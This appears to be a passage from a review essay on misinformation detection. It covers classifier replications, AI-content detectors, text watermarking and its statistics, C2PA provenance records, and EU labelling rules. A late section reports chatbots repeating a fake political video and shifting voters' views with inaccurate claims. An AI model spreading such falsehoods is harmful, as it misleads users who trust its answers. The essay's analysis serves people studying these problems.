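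The first was a neural network that classifies news articles as real or fake. It reproduced its accuracy of 99.5% on a set of 45,000 articles, in which every true article came from Reuters, but its accuracy was only 52% on a smaller set about the Syrian war. Xiao and Mayer suspected that the network had learned to recognise Reuters' house style, so they collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*. It correctly classified 73% of the Reuters articles and 67% of the *Times* articles as real. They then made half of the articles in each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style intact. Accuracy fell to 51% and 49%, no better than chance. The published breakdown of errors is hard to reconcile with the results on the unaltered articles, but the overall accuracy is enough to support the conclusion of Xiao and Mayer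 (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, that the classifier showed "no semantic understanding" of the articles.

Xiao and Mayer also reproduced the results of TrollMagnifier, which looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Only one of its six features consistently gave an accuracy above 60%, and it measured how often an account commented on the same posts as known trolls. Most of the others were no better than chance. Because the method finds accounts that interact with trolls people have already identified, it can't discover a new kind of troll, and it may flag ordinary users who join the same discussions.

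The last replication is closest to the 2020 paper. Baly and colleagues had rated 1,066 news sites as low, mixed or high in factuality, using the text of their articles, their Wikipedia pages, their Twitter accounts, their web addresses and their traffic. Accuracy was 65.4% with all of these features and 64.4% with the articles alone, so the system was in effect relying on the text. Removing traffic made no difference. Traffic alone gave 50.8%, the same as rating every site "high", because 542 of the 1,066 sites had that rating.

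The review strongly supports the 2020 paper's warning about methods that work in research but not in practice. It provides much less evidence about infrastructure features, because Xiao and Mayer did not rerun the 2020 classifier, and the website classifier they did rerun used hardly any of the registration, certificate and hosting data that Feamster and his co-authors had relied on. Xiao and Mayer also left a fuller treatment of detection with large language models to future work, so their results don't show how well current AI models can check claims.

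### Looking at a site's neighbours

More recently, Carragher and colleagues tried to judge sites using data on links between websites, and reported an F1 score of 0.96 on a popular benchmark. That benchmark is also small and curated, with 79 unreliable sites and 58 news sites. For their own larger dataset, they excluded sites with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, which removed most of the dead domains. That cutoff would also remove almost any site in its first weeks, when the 2020 team hoped to detect it.

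Their method for discovering unknown sites is more promising. It looks for websites that appear to take part in schemes to manipulate search rankings, then examines the sites they link to. Searching there should raise the base rate, and therefore the precision, compared with scanning everything people post on Twitter. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024) reports that the precision of its own discovery process looked low against an existing list of unreliable sites, but was very high when two people checked the top results by hand. The list was out of date and had missed many of the sites. An outdated list can't explain the low precision found in 2020, because Hounsel and colleagues had also checked their sample by hand.

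Accuracy remains limited on a broader range of sites. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) classified 6,106 news domains as unreliable, questionable or reliable, based on which domains people shared in the same Telegram chats. The best model was right 63% of the time when it also used the text of the articles and 53% of the time without it, compared with 36% for random guessing. It identified 101 of the 171 unreliable domains in the test. The "questionable" category makes this task harder than the one Feamster's group set, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the test includes the doubtful sites that curated datasets often leave out, and for those sites, connections to other sites are useful but weak evidence of reliability.

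## Generative AI since 2022: detectors, watermarks and labels

SNARE, PREDATOR and the 2020 classifier all assessed where something came from. None was designed to detect whether a person or a machine had written it. Lawmakers and AI companies have put a lot of effort into that question since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Feamster appears not to have commented publicly on deepfakes, AI-written text, watermarks or AI labels in that time, although he may have raised them in a talk or a regulatory filing.

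Feamster's comments on generative AI concern problems other than misinformation. In his message about becoming director of technology policy, he listed security and privacy, equity, human rights, competition, intellectual property and consumer protection among the challenges, but not misinformation. He has also won a Google award to study what happens to the personal data people type into chatbots. He said in the University of Chicago's undated *UChicago researchers receive Google Privacy Faculty Award* that many users are "likely not even aware" that a system like ChatGPT could share this data with third parties. His doctoral student Synthia Wang added that outsiders can't see how the custom chatbots in OpenAI's store work, which makes reliable measurement difficult. Feamster had made much the same complaint about social media platforms in 2018.

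Applying Feamster's ideas to AI detectors and watermarks is an extrapolation, but his earlier work suggests four questions about any such tool. Does it match a known signal or classify new content? How many false alarms will it raise at the scale of a platform? How hard is it to evade? Who outside the company can check it?

### Detectors

An AI content detector is a classifier that looks for features typical of AI output, such as phrases that language models overuse or statistical traces that image generators leave in pictures. It scores each item, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI.

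Detectors have to classify content from generators they have not seen before, and each new generator's output has different characteristics. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on images from X posts that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections to misleading posts. Both specialised detectors and general-purpose models got steadily worse at distinguishing synthetic images from authentic ones. The biostatistician Qi Long described the same problem with text detectors in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can we still detect AI-generated content*, saying that traditional tools "just can't keep up" with how well models now imitate human writing.

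Spam changed too, but the SNARE researchers could retrain their filter every day on freshly labelled mail. A detector company can produce samples from a new AI model only after the model is released, and it can't be sure how people will edit the output before posting it.

A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million posts that people wrote themselves. How much that hurts its precision depends on how common AI content is, and it may now be very common. Hany Farid, a specialist in deepfakes, thinks that fakes make up about half of the material that reaches large audiences online, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If half of what a platform checks is synthetic, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99%. The rarity that probably did so much damage in the 2020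 pilot would no longer be a problem. But flagging nearly half of all posts would do very little to help moderators find the harmful ones.

### Text watermarks

With a watermark, detection becomes matching again, because the AI company looks for a signal it planted. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

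A language model writes roughly one word at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate and picking one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" may be about equally likely. The watermark uses a secret key and the last few words to choose between them, instead of an arbitrary random number. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check how closely a text matches the choices the key would have produced.

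SynthID-Text chooses words through a kind of tournament. In a simplified version with one round, the model draws two candidate words according to its usual probabilities. The system uses the key and the preceding words to give every word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. Since "overcast" scores 1 in some contexts and 0 in others, the model doesn't favour it overall. It favours whichever words score 1 at that point, and only someone with the key can detect this bias.

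The strength of the signal depends on how much freedom the model had. If *pᵢ* is the probability of word *i*, the two candidates are different words with probability 1 − Σ*pᵢ*². Two different candidates produce a winner with a score of 1 three times out of four, and two identical ones do so half the time. The chance that the chosen word scores 1 is therefore:

1/2 + (1 − Σ*pᵢ*²)/4

For two equally likely words, this comes to 62.5%. When only one word fits, as at the end of the title "Principia Mathematica", it is 50%, the same as for human writing. The table assumes that every choice was between two equally likely words.

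| Number of free choices | Average score of watermarked text | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 16 | 11% |
| 100 | about 63 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 250 | less than one in a million |

The real method uses more rounds, so each choice provides more evidence, but the pattern is the same. Long passages are much easier to identify than short ones, and a page of factual statements or computer code carries a weaker signal than an essay of the same length.

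Watermarking has a big advantage over stylistic detection because developers can calculate the rate of accidental matches in advance and set the threshold accordingly. They can do this because unmarked text has no connection to the key, however mechanical its style. Long and his colleagues worked out such guarantees mathematically. A platform that checks hundreds of millions of posts a day could limit accidental matches to one in a billion, though it would then miss most short watermarked posts.

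The calculation covers only accidental matches. If someone writes an article in Polish and publishes Claude's English translation, the text will carry a genuine watermark, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. The warning is right about translation but matters less for proofreading, since Anthropic expects a few corrected commas to leave too little signal to detect. The company also accepts that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

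Light editing probably leaves some of a watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it, and people can also use a different model. Srinivasan (2024) pointed out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, and that open-source models complicate detection, since whoever runs one can change how it picks words. A spammer who evades SNARE has to give up some of the volume that makes spam profitable, whereas a propagandist who switches to an unmarked model may lose only a little quality. Watermarks will therefore mostly identify people who aren't trying to evade detection.

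Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses. This lets outsiders check the system to some extent, and is far more open than what Feamster found in 2018 around the shared database of terrorist content. But a freelance writer whose client accuses her of using Claude can't run the test unless she belongs to an eligible organisation. There is a reasonable case for some restriction, because a public detector would also let evaders check whether they had succeeded.

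### Provenance metadata

Anthropic attaches a signed record to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs. The record follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The software computes a hash of the file, adds a note about how the file was made, and signs the two together with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has been altered since.

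Accidental matches are practically impossible, and any C2PA-aware program can check the record. The weakness is recall, because taking a screenshot, converting the format or saving the file again can strip the record, often without anyone intending to deceive. A missing record therefore doesn't help distinguish a deepfake from an ordinary holiday photo.

Signed records may be more useful for authentic pictures than for synthetic ones. If a camera signs a photograph of a flood when someone takes it, an editor can show that the picture is three years older than the flood it is said to show. This works only if the record stays with the picture as it is shared on social media.

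### The EU's rules on marks and labels

The law behind Anthropic's decision is the EU's AI Act, whose text is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. It requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The duty applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply, combining signed metadata with other layers of marking, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations had signed the code by August.

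Labels are meant for people to read, unlike marks, which are meant for software. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest must be clearly labelled. Such text is exempt if it has gone through genuine, documented human review and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*.

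An accurate article that nobody reviewed needs a label, but a false one may not if an editor has reviewed and approved it. This fits the law's purpose of telling readers how something was made. Neither watermarks nor labels can replace fact-checking, since a truthful press release translated by Claude carries a watermark and a lie typed by hand carries neither.

A label on AI-generated content relies on a publisher's own declaration, a detector's score or some other source, and it repeats any mistakes in that source. Honest publishers will follow a labelling rule, but a dishonest one can leave the label off and risk a penalty, which is little deterrent to an anonymous site outside Europe. Widespread labelling could even help such a site if readers come to assume that unlabelled content is genuine.

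Mike Masnick went further in an August 2026 post under Techdirt's *deepfakes* tag, arguing that the AI Act targets a threat that "never really materialized" and that the burden will fall mainly on people who use AI properly. He also thought that Anthropic was doing more than the law required. The company applies its watermark worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Masnick's point about the burden is consistent with what watermarks can and can't catch, but the evidence on whether the threat has materialised is mixed.

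### Has AI changed misinformation?

*AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of images in fact-checked claims, found that AI-generated pictures increased quickly in 2023. But when the survey's data ended that November, most of the misinformation it covered still used simple methods that no AI detector would catch, mainly presenting real pictures in a false context.

AI content seems to spread unusually well. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compared AI-generated and conventional misinformation on X. The AI posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertaining and slightly less believable. Chrysidis and colleagues likewise found disproportionate virality in a study of more than 150,000 posts, driven mainly by passive engagement rather than active discussion. Users were slower to report AI-generated posts, but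 once someone had, they agreed on a note more quickly. Both studies rely on Community Notes, so they leave out misleading posts that nobody flagged. If users are more likely to flag AI images that have gone viral, the studies will overstate how far such images usually spread.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think the focus on AI is misplaced. They argue that getting a lie in front of people willing to believe it is harder than making one. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they examined known uses of AI in 2024 elections. Half had no deceptive purpose, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. They concluded that reducing the demand for misinformation matters more than restricting the supply.

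The findings from X count somewhat against this argument. If small accounts can go viral with an AI-generated picture, getting attention has become easier for them. But people who see a fake may not believe it, and a funny one that they scroll past is weak evidence of harm.

Chatbots are a more serious challenge because they also distribute misinformation. In 2026 chatbots repeated a fake video about James Talarico, a Democratic politician in Texas. The video's maker did not have to persuade each of those users to watch it, because they had asked the chatbot a question and trusted it to answer. WAMC's *‘Bull$@#%’* (2026) raised the same worry in a report on a study of AI-produced misinformation about the 2024 election, noting that many people now rely on this technology for quick fact-checks. VCU News' *Here are five primary dangers from political AI chatbots* describes studies in *Nature*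 and *Science* in which chatbots changed voters' political views, using claims that weren't always accurate.

None of this shows that chatbots have changed the result of an election, and we can't tell from a single fake video how often they repeat fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably still right that producing more fakes does little by itself. But their argument needs amending, because a fake that gets into a popular chatbot's answers can reach people without attracting its own audience. Watermarks would help almost nothing here, because the user already knows that an AI wrote the answer and needs to know whether it is true.

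### Where infrastructure features still help

Chatbots that search the web and platforms that recommend links both have to decide which sites to trust. The features that Hounsel and colleagues used in 2020 are still relevant to that decision because they don't depend on a site's text. Using a language model to write fluent articles for a fake local newspaper doesn't change the date its domain was registered.

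NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has identified 3,006 of what it calls AI content farms, sites that publish a substantial amount of AI-generated material without disclosing it. That is more than double the number a year earlier, and NewsGuard reports 300 to 500 new ones a month. Software from Pangram Labs flags the candidates, and analysts then remove the false positives. Feamster and his co-authors recommended the same division of labour for spam.

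Infrastructure features could make the automatic step more accurate. In a hypothetical case, one site in 1,000 is AI-written disinformation. An infrastructure classifier catches 85% of these sites and flags 10% of the others. A text detector catches 90% and flags 5% of the others, mostly harmless sites that use AI. Alone, the infrastructure classifier has a precision of under 1% and the text detector about 2%. If their errors are independent, counting only the sites that both flag would catch about 77% of the disinformation, with a precision of roughly 13%. The real gain would be smaller because the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, both could easily wrongly flag a hobbyist's new AI-written blog.

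Infrastructure features have probably weakened too. The 2020 classifier learned from sites that existed before language models could write passable news, and its success in the curated test may have depended partly on dead domains. Language models also make it easier to fill a site with harmless stories for a year while its domain ages. Hanley and Durumeric's *Machine-Made Media* found machine-written articles on mainstream news websites as well as misinformation sites, although they were increasing much faster on the latter. Infrastructure features can't distinguish an article with an invented quotation from an accurate one in the same established newspaper, because both have the same domain, certificate and host.

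Social media posts are the clearest limit. Every post on X comes from X's own domain and servers, so the features that Hounsel and colleagues used are identical no matter who wrote it. This is the webmail problem from 2009 on a much larger scale. The closest substitutes are facts about the account, such as when it was created, how often it posts and which other accounts it acts with. Outsiders can see some of these facts, but only the platform has all of them.
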